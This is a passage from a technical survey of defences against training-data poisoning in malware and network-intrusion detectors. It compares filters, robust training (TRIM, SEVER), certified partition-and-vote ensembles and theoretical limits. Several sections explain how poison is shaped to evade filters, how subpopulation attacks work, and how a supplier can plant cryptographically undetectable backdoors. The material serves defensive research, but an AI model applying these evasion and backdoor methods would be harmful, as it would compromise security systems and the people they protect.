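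Clustering filters divide the samples into groups and treat some groups as suspicious, for example because they are small or because a model trained on the other groups misclassifies them. They rely on poison forming its own group. Genuine software can also form such groups, since ten versions of one program can be as similar to each other as ten poisoned files. Poison may also not form a group if the attacker adds the trigger to many kinds of program. In tests by Utomo and colleagues, the clustering method HDBSCAN caught 64% to 77% of the poison from two conspicuous strategies but only 27% to 44% from two subtler ones.

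A nearest-neighbour filter finds isolated samples and a clustering filter finds groups. Even when both are used, an attacker can usually evade them with poisoned files that are neither isolated nor in a separate cluster, especially if those files mix with genuine ones.

### A limit on the damage

Testing individual attacks cannot rule out a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated how much damage any attack could do to a detector protected by a given filter. The basic version of their calculation requires a fixed filter, one that the attacker's data cannot change.

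Let ε be the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any sample the filter accepts)

The loss is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the mixed data, so the trained model's loss on that data is no higher than θ's, which is at most U(θ). Since no sample has a negative loss, the trained model's loss on the clean part is also at most U(θ). Every θ therefore gives a valid upper limit, and the defender can look for the lowest one.

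For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data, and the filter rejects every sample on which that model's loss exceeds 1.5. If the attacker adds three poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. With the loss function used in the paper, each misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so the trained detector misclassifies at most 9.5% of the clean data. If the filter accepted samples with a loss of 20, the limit would be 0.65, which is too high to be useful.

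The search alternates between finding the accepted sample on which the current model does worst and adjusting the model to do better on it. The samples found along the way also form a real attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, no other attack could do much more.

The guarantee is approximate. It assumes enough data for errors on the clean training samples to predict errors on new ones, and a filter that discards no clean samples that matter much. It holds for simple models such as linear classifiers, but not for neural networks, where an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution. The calculation also requires the clean data separate from any poisoned data, so it can help in choosing a filter but cannot certify a detector already trained on a mixture of the two.

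### When the poison moves the filter

Steinhardt and colleagues combined the sphere and slab filters and tested them on two image collections and two text collections. They first gave the filter the true class means, which no real operator would have. They then repeated the image tests with means calculated from the poisoned data. The table leaves out the Enron spam collection, where attacks were also easier than on the images.

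| Data | Error without poison | Poisoned samples per 100 clean | Error with true means | Error with means from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the digits 1 and 7 | 1% | 30 | At most 4% (calculated limit 7%) | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 30 | At most 4% (calculated limit 10%) | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12% | 3 | 23% | Not tested |

The film reviews were vulnerable even with an ideal filter. They had 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, compared with 784 for the digits. If every feature varies by about one unit, a typical sample lies about √d units from the mean, where d is the number of features, so with 10,000 features it lies about 100 units away. The filter's sphere has to be large enough to keep these ordinary samples, which lets an attacker move a poisoned sample just as far in the one direction that does most harm. Malware detectors with thousands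 of features could have the same problem, although some of their features vary much more than others.

On the images, most of the damage came from letting the poison influence the filter. If poison makes up a share p of a class and all lies a distance L from the clean mean, it pulls the calculated mean towards itself by pL. The filter then measures its distance as only (1 − p)L, so the attacker can place it at a distance of

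L = r / (1 − p)

At 1% poison, the attacker gains about 1% in distance, and at 50% the distance doubles. In the experiments, the poison also changed the angle of the slab, so the attacker could place samples far outside the region the original filter would have accepted. The filter still protected the digits when there were five or fewer poisoned samples per 100 clean ones.

An attacker who supplies 0.1% of a malware collection can barely move the average of a whole class. But if the company filters each malware family or program type separately, the attacker can move a small group's average much more. In a group with 40 genuine files and 20 poisoned ones, the poisoned fraction p is one third, and the attacker can place poisoned files 50% further out.

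The defender can avoid this by calculating the filter's reference from verified data that the attacker can't influence. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) shows that this isn't always safe for a classifier that updates continuously. The slab filter fails if the region it accepts for either class includes the point where all features are zero and some space around it. Samples on opposite sides of that point push the classifier in opposite directions, so the attacker can combine them to bring it as close as they like to a model of their choice. Getting ten times closer takes a fixed number of extra samples. With a narrower slab, all accepted samples may push the classifier the same way along the line between the class means, in which case no amount of poison can move it the other way.

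A narrow slab based on old verified data also blocks more new kinds of legitimate software as time passes. The operator has to keep adding newly verified samples to the reference, which means checking them more carefully than the ordinary training data.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

In 2018 the same three researchers asked instead how much damage an attacker could do while getting past several common filters. These included filters based on distance from the class mean, nearest neighbours, training loss (which flags samples the model fits poorly), and singular-value decomposition (which flags samples that don't follow the main patterns in the data).

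The three attacks use two ideas. The attacker places the poisoned samples close together, so that each has near neighbours and the group can influence the patterns that a filter learns. The attacker also searches for the most damaging samples that satisfy the filter's rules.

| Data | Poison added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam emails | 3% | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3% | 12% | 29% |

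Earlier attacks that were not designed to evade the filters had failed, so tests using only those attacks would have made the filters look effective. The result is therefore evidence of a weakness in such testing as much as in the filters.

The 2017 experiments also suggest this. One simple attack copied clean samples and gave them the opposite label, and another started from poisoned samples and gradually adjusted them to do more harm. On the image data, both did clearly less damage than the attack produced by the search for the limit, apparently because wrong labels alone were too weak and the gradual adjustments got stuck.

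### From overall error to a single malware family

The attacks in both papers aim to raise the overall error, which makes them availability attacks. A limit on overall error gives little protection against an integrity attack. If the error over all files is at most M, then the error within a group that makes up a share q of those files is at most

M / q

With a limit of 7%, the formula gives a maximum of 70% for a group that makes up a tenth of the files. For a malware family that makes up 0.1% of the files, it gives 7,000%, which is no limit.

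The ways of getting past the filters do carry over. A filter checks only where a sample lies, so in either kind of attack, near-copies can keep one another from being flagged, and any poison within the accepted region gets through. An attacker targeting one malware family also has an easier task, because they need to change only a small part of what the detector has learned. They can use fewer samples, and those samples may not need to lie near the edge of the accepted region.

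The integrity attacker is more restricted in one respect, because their poison has to contain the same trigger as the later intrusion or generally resemble it. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can use whatever poison does the most harm. A defender who knew which malware to expect could look more closely at similar training data. Defenders usually don't know, but a company might do this for malware families that have already attacked its customers.

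### Recent tests on security data

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* provides the most direct recent evidence about filters in malware detection. It tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class before retraining. The table gives the average attack success rate across eight detectors when the poison's wrong labels came from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 antivirus products together. An attack counts as successful if the detector misses a malicious target or flags a harmless one.

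| Filter | What it looks for | Microsoft Defender labels | 13-product labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Spectral signatures | A shared direction | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Sphere and slab | Distance from the class mean | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of activations | 90.2% | 84.6% |
| Training loss | Samples with an unusual loss | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| SCAn | A class that splits into two groups | 94.0% | 84.8% |

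These averages come from the paper's results for each detector and differ by up to two points from the averages it prints.

Poison made up about 3.7% of the training data, split evenly between the two classes, so a filter that ranked it as most suspicious could have removed all of it within the 5% allowance. Instead, the filters must have discarded many clean files and kept much of the poison. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned files closely resembling ordinary ones in the features the detectors use.

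Results varied considerably between detectors. SCAn reduced the attack's success against MalGraph, which represents programs as graphs, from 90% to 66.7%. The attack's success against MalConv2, a network that reads bytes, rose from 86.7% to 91.7% with spectral signatures, but this difference of three targets out of 60 may be due to chance.

The filters failed even though the attacker in these tests did not know which filter the defender would use and did not adapt the poison to it. An attacker who knew the filter could presumably do at least as well.

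Utomo and colleagues did not test an informed attacker either. Some of their trigger values happened to be hard for the filters to find, but they chose all of them by fixed rules and left to future work an attacker who optimises for both success and concealment. Their setup also helped the defender. They configured the isolation forest to treat 2% of the data as abnormal and the spectral filter to remove 2%, when the true poison rate was 1%. A real operator would not know that rate. All the filters used only 32 important features, which excluded most of the irrelevant variation.

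Researchers also built filters for malware and network data between 2021 and 2025. Some flag samples on which several models disagree, while others train models in nested stages or cluster the data after reducing the number of features. Disagreement is a promising signal when an attacker can deceive one model but not the rest, but it is weaker when all the models train on the same poisoned data, because they may all learn the same backdoor and agree.

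For network intrusion detection, Apurba and colleagues did not test their ranking defence against an attacker who knew how it scored records.

### Testing a filter against someone who knows it

In a fair test, the attacker knows the filter's rule, its thresholds and how it calculates its reference. The attacker then looks for the most effective poison that the filter will accept, and the tester retrains the detector on whatever passes. For an integrity attack, the important result is how many of the intended malicious files the retrained detector misses. The share of poison caught can be misleading, because the few samples that get through may be enough for the attack to succeed.

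The tester should also report how much clean data the filter discarded, and what kind, because a filter can catch nearly any poison if it is allowed to discard half the training set.

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the filter and all of the clean training data. They justify this by the security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, and point out that a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. Few real attackers would know every clean sample, though, so testing a filter under this assumption estimates the worst case. A filter that fails the test may still stop cruder attacks. For example, a filter for near-copies would probably have removed most of the ransomware variants that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal.

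## Training methods that limit the effect of poison

However good a filter is, some poison will usually get past it. Robust training limits how far any small group of samples can change the detector, so the remaining poison does little harm even if no one finds it. ANTIDOTE, for example, used medians to reduce the influence of an attacker's traffic.

### Why a median is hard to move

Suppose nine harmless programs have sizes of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 megabytes. Their mean and median are both 5. If an attacker adds a program of 955 megabytes, the mean rises to 100, but the median rises only to 5.5. To push the median outside the range of harmless sizes, the attacker would have to add nine huge programs, as many as there are harmless ones.

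Taking the median of each feature separately gives much weaker protection when a detector has thousands of features. Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned and every poisoned value lies just above the median. If the clean values follow a normal distribution, the median moves by only about 0.0127 standard deviations, and none of the poisoned values looks odd. But the attacker can do this in all *d* features at once, and together the shifts amount to

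0.0127 × √d

For the 2,568 features of *EMBER2024*, that would be 0.64 standard deviations, about 50 times the shift in one feature.

Discarding samples far from the average also works less well with many features, as the tests on film reviews suggested. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) say in *Sever* that simple outlier removal can withstand only a poison rate of the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of features. With 2,568 features, that is about 2%, though the true limit could be several times higher or lower.

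### Training on the samples that fit best

Trimmed-loss training drops the samples that the model fits worst. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The defender must supply the number of clean samples, *n*. TRIM fits a model to *n* randomly chosen samples and measures its error on every sample in the training set. It then fits a new model to the *n* samples with the smallest errors, and repeats the measuring and refitting until the loss stops changing. A sample dropped in one round can return in the next if the new model fits it better.

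The simplest model is a single number, the mean. Suppose the clean readings are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 14, and an attacker adds a 60. TRIM keeps five of the six readings and drops the 60. But if the attacker adds a 9 instead, TRIM drops the 14, a rare but genuine reading, and keeps the planted 9, whichever five readings it starts with.

TRIM's guarantee has the same gap. Let α be the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, and let L be the average loss of a model trained only on the clean data. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, there are at least (1 − α)n clean samples on which its mean squared error is at most

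L / (1 − α)

This limit holds because TRIM could have chosen exactly the n clean samples, so the total loss of its best solution can't exceed nL. At most αn of the samples it keeps are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean, and their average loss can't exceed L/(1 − α). With 20 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 1.25L.

This guarantee doesn't cover the other αn clean samples. If the malware company in the earlier example used a trimmed loss to guard against 300 poisoned files, the guarantee could leave out 300 genuine ones. Those 300 could include every file from several malware families, since many families have only a few files. TRIM may also stop at a solution that isn't the best one, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

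TRIM did very well in its own tests, which covered drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with poison rates from 4% to 20%. On house prices, one attack raised the error of an undefended model to 60 times its normal level. RANSAC, an older method that fits models to random subsets, still left the error at 4.66 times normal. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of normal for the two main types of regression, apart from one case where it was 6.42% lower.

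But all of these were availability attacks on regression. TRIM has more difficulty removing a backdoor from a classifier, because a detector that has learned the trigger fits the poisoned files well. A filter based on training loss also did little against the attacks in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.

The defender also has to guess the number of poisoned samples. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tried estimates from 0% to 10% and found that TRIM's results depended heavily on the estimate. The error increased if the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, or too high, because TRIM removed clean samples and sometimes useful structure with them.

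### Removing samples that pull the same way

SEVER, the method that Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed, examines each sample's gradient, which describes how strongly and in which direction the sample pulls on the model's parameters. At the end of training, these pulls roughly cancel out. A small amount of poison can only offset the pull of many clean samples if the poisoned samples pull hard and in the same direction. SEVER looks for this pattern:

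1. Train the model on all the samples that remain.
2. Calculate each sample's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its gradient along that direction, and discard samples with high scores.
5. Repeat until the gradients no longer vary more than clean data should.

In the version with a guarantee, step 4 is partly random. A sample with half the highest score has a 50% chance of removal.

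The method works with many features because poison that moves an average far also adds a lot of variance. As the calculation for spectral signatures showed, poison that makes up 1% of the samples starts to stand out at about 10 standard deviations from the mean, where it moves the mean by only about 0.1 standard deviations. In general, poison that makes up a fraction ε of the samples can move the mean by roughly √ε standard deviations without standing out, whatever the number of features.

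SEVER's guarantee has the same form. If the spread of the clean gradients is bounded by σ in every direction, then with at least 90% probability the average clean gradient at the final model is at most of the order of σ√ε. For a linear classifier, such a small average gradient means that the loss on clean data is close to the lowest possible, but a neural network can also have one at a bad solution.

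The condition on σ assumes that clean data doesn't have too many extreme gradients, which may be unrealistic in malware detection. If the detector keeps misclassifying a new malware family, that family's files, like poison, produce large gradients in the same direction. SEVER could therefore discard them as poison, even though the detector needs them to learn about the family.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on spam from the Enron collection, using the attack that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang designed to get past filters. Without poison, the error was 3%. With one poisoned email for every 100 clean ones, the worst attack raised the error to 7.34% with SEVER and to between 13.43% and 20.48% with the other methods.

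With three poisoned emails per 100, SEVER's worst error was 13.53%. Some of the poison had zero gradients in the first round of removal because the model classified it correctly, so SEVER could detect it only after removing other poison. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that had caused trouble. SEVER might never detect a backdoor this way, since a detector can classify the poisoned files correctly in every round.

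For these tests, the researchers used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of each class, based on the known amount of poison. The share has to be large enough to handle an attacker who puts all the poison in the smaller class. If that class makes up a quarter of the data and the attacker adds three poisoned emails per 100 clean ones, the rule removes about 12% of each class. When all the poison is in the smaller class, everything the rule removes from the other class is clean.

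Removing unusual data can help. In a separate test on drug discovery data, SEVER and the simpler methods all did better than ordinary training when there was very little poison, apparently because they also removed a few natural outliers. Removing outliers is riskier for a security company, because they may be the first examples of a new attack.

### A vote among many small models

TRIM and SEVER limit the average loss, which can stay low even if the detector misses a whole malware family. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead provides a certificate for each verdict. The method uses a hash function, a fixed calculation on a sample's contents, to assign each training sample to one of many groups. It then trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new input.

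A sample that an attacker inserts enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote 140 to 110 that a file is malicious. Each vote that switches sides narrows the lead by two. After 14 switches the vote is 126 to 124, and the file still counts as malicious. The fifteenth switch produces a tie. In general, the number of inserted samples that cannot change the result is

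(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner. In the example, no 14 inserted samples can change the verdict, and no 15 can if ties count as malicious. A defender worried about integrity attacks should therefore count ties as malicious.

Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another, and the two may belong to different groups. The certificate in the example therefore covers 14 insertions but only seven alterations. The certificate also requires repeatable training, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random numbers used for each model.

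The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use the certificate. If the detector has trained on data with up to 14 inserted samples and votes 140 to 110, training without those samples would have produced the same verdict. This holds for any attack within this limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct. If the detector would have missed some malware even with clean training data, the certificate shows only that poison didn't cause the mistake.

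### What the guarantee costs

At a poison rate of 0.1%, 600 of 600,000 samples are poisoned, far more than the 14 in the example. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models can withstand at most 125 insertions. Withstanding 600 would take at least 1,200 unanimous models, each trained on about 500 samples. If only three quarters of the models agreed, it would take about 2,400 models, each trained on about 250 samples.

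Small training sets produce less accurate models. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted training images at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
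|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

On the digits, the vote withstood changes equal to about 0.8% of the training set with fairly little loss of accuracy. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, which is a better guide to how it would do on difficult tasks. The vote of 50 models got 70% right and withstood nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set, whereas ordinary image classifiers trained on all 50,000 images get well over 90% right. With more models, the certificate got weaker because the models were too inaccurate to agree.

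Detection of rare malware families is likely to suffer most, because the vote limits the influence of a small number of files whether they are genuine or poisoned. If a family has ten training files, at most ten of the 250 models are trained on any of them. The others can detect the family only if it resembles other malware.

The certificate is most useful against very small attacks. The smallest attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* used five files per target, and a vote of 140 to 110 would withstand it if the attacker planted no more than 14 files in total. The backdoors in Windows detectors used 1,500 to 6,000 files, far more than a certificate from 250 models can cover.

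Even with a limit of five files per uploader, an attacker with three accounts could plant 15, which is more than that vote can withstand.

### Triggers that work without poison

A certificate can also cover a backdoor if the models vote on the file with the trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this holds only if the trigger doesn't already work on a model trained without poison. If it does, the models will agree on the wrong answer, and the certificate will guarantee only that poison can't change that answer.

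This condition often fails for malware, as it did in the Windows test of poisoning against drift detection. *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (2022) reports similar behaviour on EMBER. Its defence, Nested Training, raised the share of backdoored malware caught by a poisoned detector from 3.42% to 93.2%. But without the defence, a detector that had not been poisoned caught only 3.57%. The defence worked well against these files, but the results suggest that it was mostly correcting evasion rather than the effects of poisoning.

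*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) combines protection against poisoned training data with protection against triggers in the input. It trains models on separate groups of data, then uses an existing method to check whether a limited change to the input could alter each model's answer. Models that fail this check can't count towards the guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the trigger stays within the allowed amount of change.

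### Stronger certificates from fewer models

The basic certificate assumes that one poisoned sample can take complete control of a model, but it usually takes more. If changing any model's answer in the 140 to 110 vote took at least three poisoned samples, an attacker would need at least 45 to force a tie, so the vote would withstand 44. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this kind of information about individual models. It reports stronger guarantees with far fewer models, which also leaves each model more data to learn from. However, the method covers only attackers who change labels, not those who upload new files.

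*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller groups and trains several models on each group. One poisoned sample can then affect several votes, but the certificate can account for exactly which ones. Improvements of this kind may be limited, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

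Researchers are also trying to certify a single model, which would avoid dividing the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on where poisoning could move the parameters during training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats ordinary training as an exact optimisation problem and produces either a proof of safety or a working attack. The computation this requires usually becomes very large as models and datasets grow, so the method is hard to apply to a detector trained on hundreds of thousands of files.

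### Tests on security data

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 test certified training on malware or intrusion data, and the clearest examples are older. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) tested a certified defence on both images and malware, and *PECAN* later reported stronger and more efficient protection against backdoors. Some other certificates for malware detectors, such as the one in *DRSM*, cover evasion but not poisoning.

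Researchers have also tested defences without certificates. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) group similar samples and isolate the suspicious groups over several rounds of scoring, a little like SEVER with groups instead of single samples. They tested the method on network traffic and malware. *PBP* (2024) repairs a malware classifier after training, using 1% of the training data. It reports that the success rate of backdoor attacks fell from 100% to almost zero, including for the attack that protects a single malware family. That is much better than most filters achieved, but the tests used known attacks and don't guarantee protection against new ones.

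In August 2026, *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* reported a test of partition-and-vote with 15 models. The attacker got less than 1% of inputs misclassified at poison rates up to 15%, but 28% at a rate of 40%. These results were measured against particular attacks. Fifteen models can certify a verdict against at most seven inserted samples, and a poison rate of 15% would exceed that number in any realistic dataset.

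The vote can still help beyond the certified limit if an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned samples in each model's training data. Dividing the data evenly reduces the number of poisoned samples in each group but leaves the poison rate unchanged. In the cellular test, using more models made the attack less successful but also lowered accuracy.

The five-model vote in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* was much less successful. The attacker planted 100 files per target, so each model received about 20, and five files had often been enough to fool a detector trained on all the data. With 250 models, the 100 files could change at most 100 votes, so the majority would still be correct if at least 226 models recognised the target without poison. But each model would have fewer than 1,000 programs to learn from, and the results on CIFAR-10 make it doubtful that so many would recognise the target.

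## Poison that no filter or training rule can tell from rare legitimate data

Filters and robust training both have trouble with rare but genuine files. TRIM can discard them, and a vote among many small models gives them little influence. Better algorithms may reduce the problem, but an attacker can sometimes supply exactly the training data that an honest source would have, and then no algorithm that looks only at the data can tell the attacker from the honest source.

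### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a company's training set includes 60 programs with nearly identical features, all labelled harmless. They could be correctly labelled versions of a driver tool from a small manufacturer, or a new malware family that an attacker has managed to get labelled harmless. The detector trains only on features and labels, which are identical in both cases.

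Any filter will therefore keep or discard the same files in both worlds, and training will produce the same detector. If that detector passes such programs, it misses malware in the second world, and if it flags them, it blocks the driver tool in the first. Random choices during training don't help, because a detector that flags these programs with probability p is wrong with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, and at least one of those is 50% or more.

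A certificate doesn't help either. It can guarantee that the verdict would be the same without the 60 files, but that verdict is wrong in one of the worlds.

With a clean-label backdoor, the 60 programs are harmless in both worlds. The worlds differ only in what malware appears later, so even a perfect check of the labels could not tell them apart.

The two worlds need not be equally likely. If honest driver tools are far more common than attacks of this kind, the company can reasonably accept the files, but it will then also accept poisoned files whenever an attacker supplies them.

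### How much poison any method can tolerate

Kearns and Li turned this argument into a general limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They used a model that Valiant introduced in 1985, in which the learner asks for examples of each class and an attacker answers a share β of the requests. The attacker knows the truth and has unlimited computing power. The learner must keep its error below ε on each class, so a malware detector's false negative and false positive rates must both be below ε.

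Suppose ε is 1% and there are two rare kinds of program, A and B. In one world A is malware and B is harmless, and in the other it is the reverse. Whichever kind is malicious makes up 1% of all malware, and the other makes up 1% of all harmless files. The attacker adds files with the wrong labels until 10,000 examples of each class look like this:

| Kind of program | Labelled malicious | Labelled harmless |
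|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 99 |
| B | 99 | 99 |
| Other malware | 9,802 | 0 |
| Other harmless programs | 0 | 9,802 |

If A is the malware, the attacker supplied the B files labelled malicious and the A files labelled harmless. If B is the malware, the attacker supplied the other two groups. The numbers are the same either way, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of at least 1%.

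The two worlds look identical when the attacker's share β equals the rare kind's share of what remains, (1 − β)ε. Solving for β gives the limit:

β = ε / (1 + ε)

For ε = 1%, this is 0.99%. At that poison rate or above, no method can guarantee an error below 1% in general, however much data or computing power it has. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that learning also takes more and more data as the poison rate approaches the limit. If the rate is Δ below it, the number of examples needed is at least of the order of

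ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where d measures how flexible the model is. Halving the gap quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

The limit applies only to a method that has to work for every possible mix of files, including one with rare groups of the worst possible size. A defender who knows more about the data may be able to tolerate more poison. Kearns and Li show that for many simple kinds of model, a learner can reach an error below ε if the poison rate is under ε/4 (0.25% in this example), although finding such a model may take impractically long.

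Random label errors do much less harm than errors an attacker chooses. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient methods can reach high accuracy even when nearly half the labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random.

A detector that meets the 1% target can still miss a whole family that makes up 0.2% of all malware, since it would have to miss five such families to reach a 1% false negative rate. Hiding one family also takes less poison than the general limit suggests. If the training set contains 600 correctly labelled files from the family, about 600 similar files with the wrong label are enough to make the evidence ambiguous, and if it contains only five, five are enough.

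### Poisoning one small group

Jagielski and Severi tested such attacks on images, film reviews and census records. The attacker had similar data from the same source as the victim's training data, but not the training data itself. The attacker trained a stand-in model on this data, grouped samples that the model represented similarly, and chose one group as the target. The attacker then added samples from that group, with the wrong label, to the victim's training data.

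The table shows how much this raised the error on new samples from the target group when the attacker planted about one sample for each genuine one. The figures are averages over the five most affected groups.

| Data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 32.7 points | 61.6 points |
| UTKFace portraits | 13.2 points | 38.5 points |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.9 points | 12.9 points |

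Larger models were more vulnerable, perhaps because they learn more rules that apply only to one group. In the most striking case, 126 planted photographs, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error on one group by 74 points.

These results probably overstate the danger to a typical group, because the averages include only the worst-hit ones. When the attacker chose the CIFAR-10 groups using a different type of network from the victim's, the average damage fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points. The larger models' error outside the target group rose by 0.5 to 2.9 points on average, which an operator might notice. None of the data came from malware or network traffic, and the attacker controlled the labels of the planted samples.

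Jagielski and Severi also prove that a learner cannot resist such an attack if it gives each group a single label based only on the labels within that group. If *n* training samples fall into *k* groups, the smallest group has at most n/k samples. An attacker who copies all of them with the opposite label creates a tie, and one more sample breaks it. The number needed can be far below n/k when groups differ in size. With 1,000 samples in five groups, n/k is 200, but if the smallest group makes up 1% of the data, about 20 planted samples will usually be enough.

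Nearest-neighbour methods behave roughly like the learners in the theorem, and neural networks may too. But real models also learn from similarities between groups, which can protect a small group. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two planted samples for every genuine one.

Existing defences gave inconsistent protection. Jagielski and Severi gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned samples, which no real operator would know. On the portraits, TRIM cut the damage to one group from 31 points to 6 but raised it for another from 24 to 26. A small artificial example shows how TRIM can increase the damage. When 30 planted samples outnumbered the 20 genuine ones in a group, the model learned the attacker's label. The genuine samples then fitted the model worst, so TRIM discarded them.

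In one test on the portraits, activation clustering found all of the poison but also removed so much genuine data that the training set shrank by a quarter. The damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

### When a backdoor is also a natural feature

A filter that looks for backdoors has a similar problem, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in an image classifier's training set and left the labels unchanged. The classifier then tended to label other pictures containing a hat as cats. A picture of a cat in a hat is unusual, but it is correctly labelled and could easily be genuine.

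Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on unaltered data label the whole picture "tennis ball". The malware triggers that fooled unpoisoned detectors are similar. A scan that reports every feature with such an effect will therefore report many that are not the result of poisoning.

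Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Some assume that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones, an assumption that correctly labelled poison can violate. Partition-and-vote certificates assume that a model can do well without patterns that appear in only a few samples. *EX-RAY* (2021) tries to separate planted backdoors from natural ones by comparing the features in a trigger with those that normally distinguish two classes. This may work well against many attacks, but it also relies on an assumption.

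Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training sample with the feature changes the model's output on other samples that have it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on such samples when the training set contains *k* of them, where the output measures how strongly the model favours the label they carry. A backdoor has to change the model's behaviour with few samples, so its strength must be high for some *k*. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could have used it as a better trigger.

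To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the training data, or 20% in one test with more poison. Accuracy on images with the trigger had been as low as 11%, and it returned to between 83% and 85% in all eight tests. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

An older filter, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the tests, but in one of the other two it restored accuracy on images with the trigger to only 71%. The new method was more consistent, but its assumption is risky for malware detection. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since one more picture of it can teach a model a lot. A small malware family may also be a strong feature, so this filter, like SEVER, could discard files the detector needs. The method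 can also fail when there is too much poison. In one test, half the training set contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger seemed weak. The researchers fixed this by using smaller parts of the data, but they knew which images were poisoned.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

A company that buys a detector from a dishonest supplier is in a worse position. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that the supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

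Their first construction works for any classifier. The supplier adds a hidden check based on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can verify. If an input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. A customer who can only submit inputs and look at the answers has no practical chance of finding an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Someone who examines the classifier's code might still find the check.

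The second construction withstands even that examination, but it covers only certain simple models. In one type, each input passes through randomly chosen functions, and a final layer is trained on the results. The supplier follows the agreed training method and doesn't alter the customer's training data, so filtering the data doesn't help. But the supplier replaces the random numbers used to choose the functions with specially chosen ones that look random to anyone without the key. The customer can inspect the finished model, the training data and the random numbers, and still find nothing wrong.

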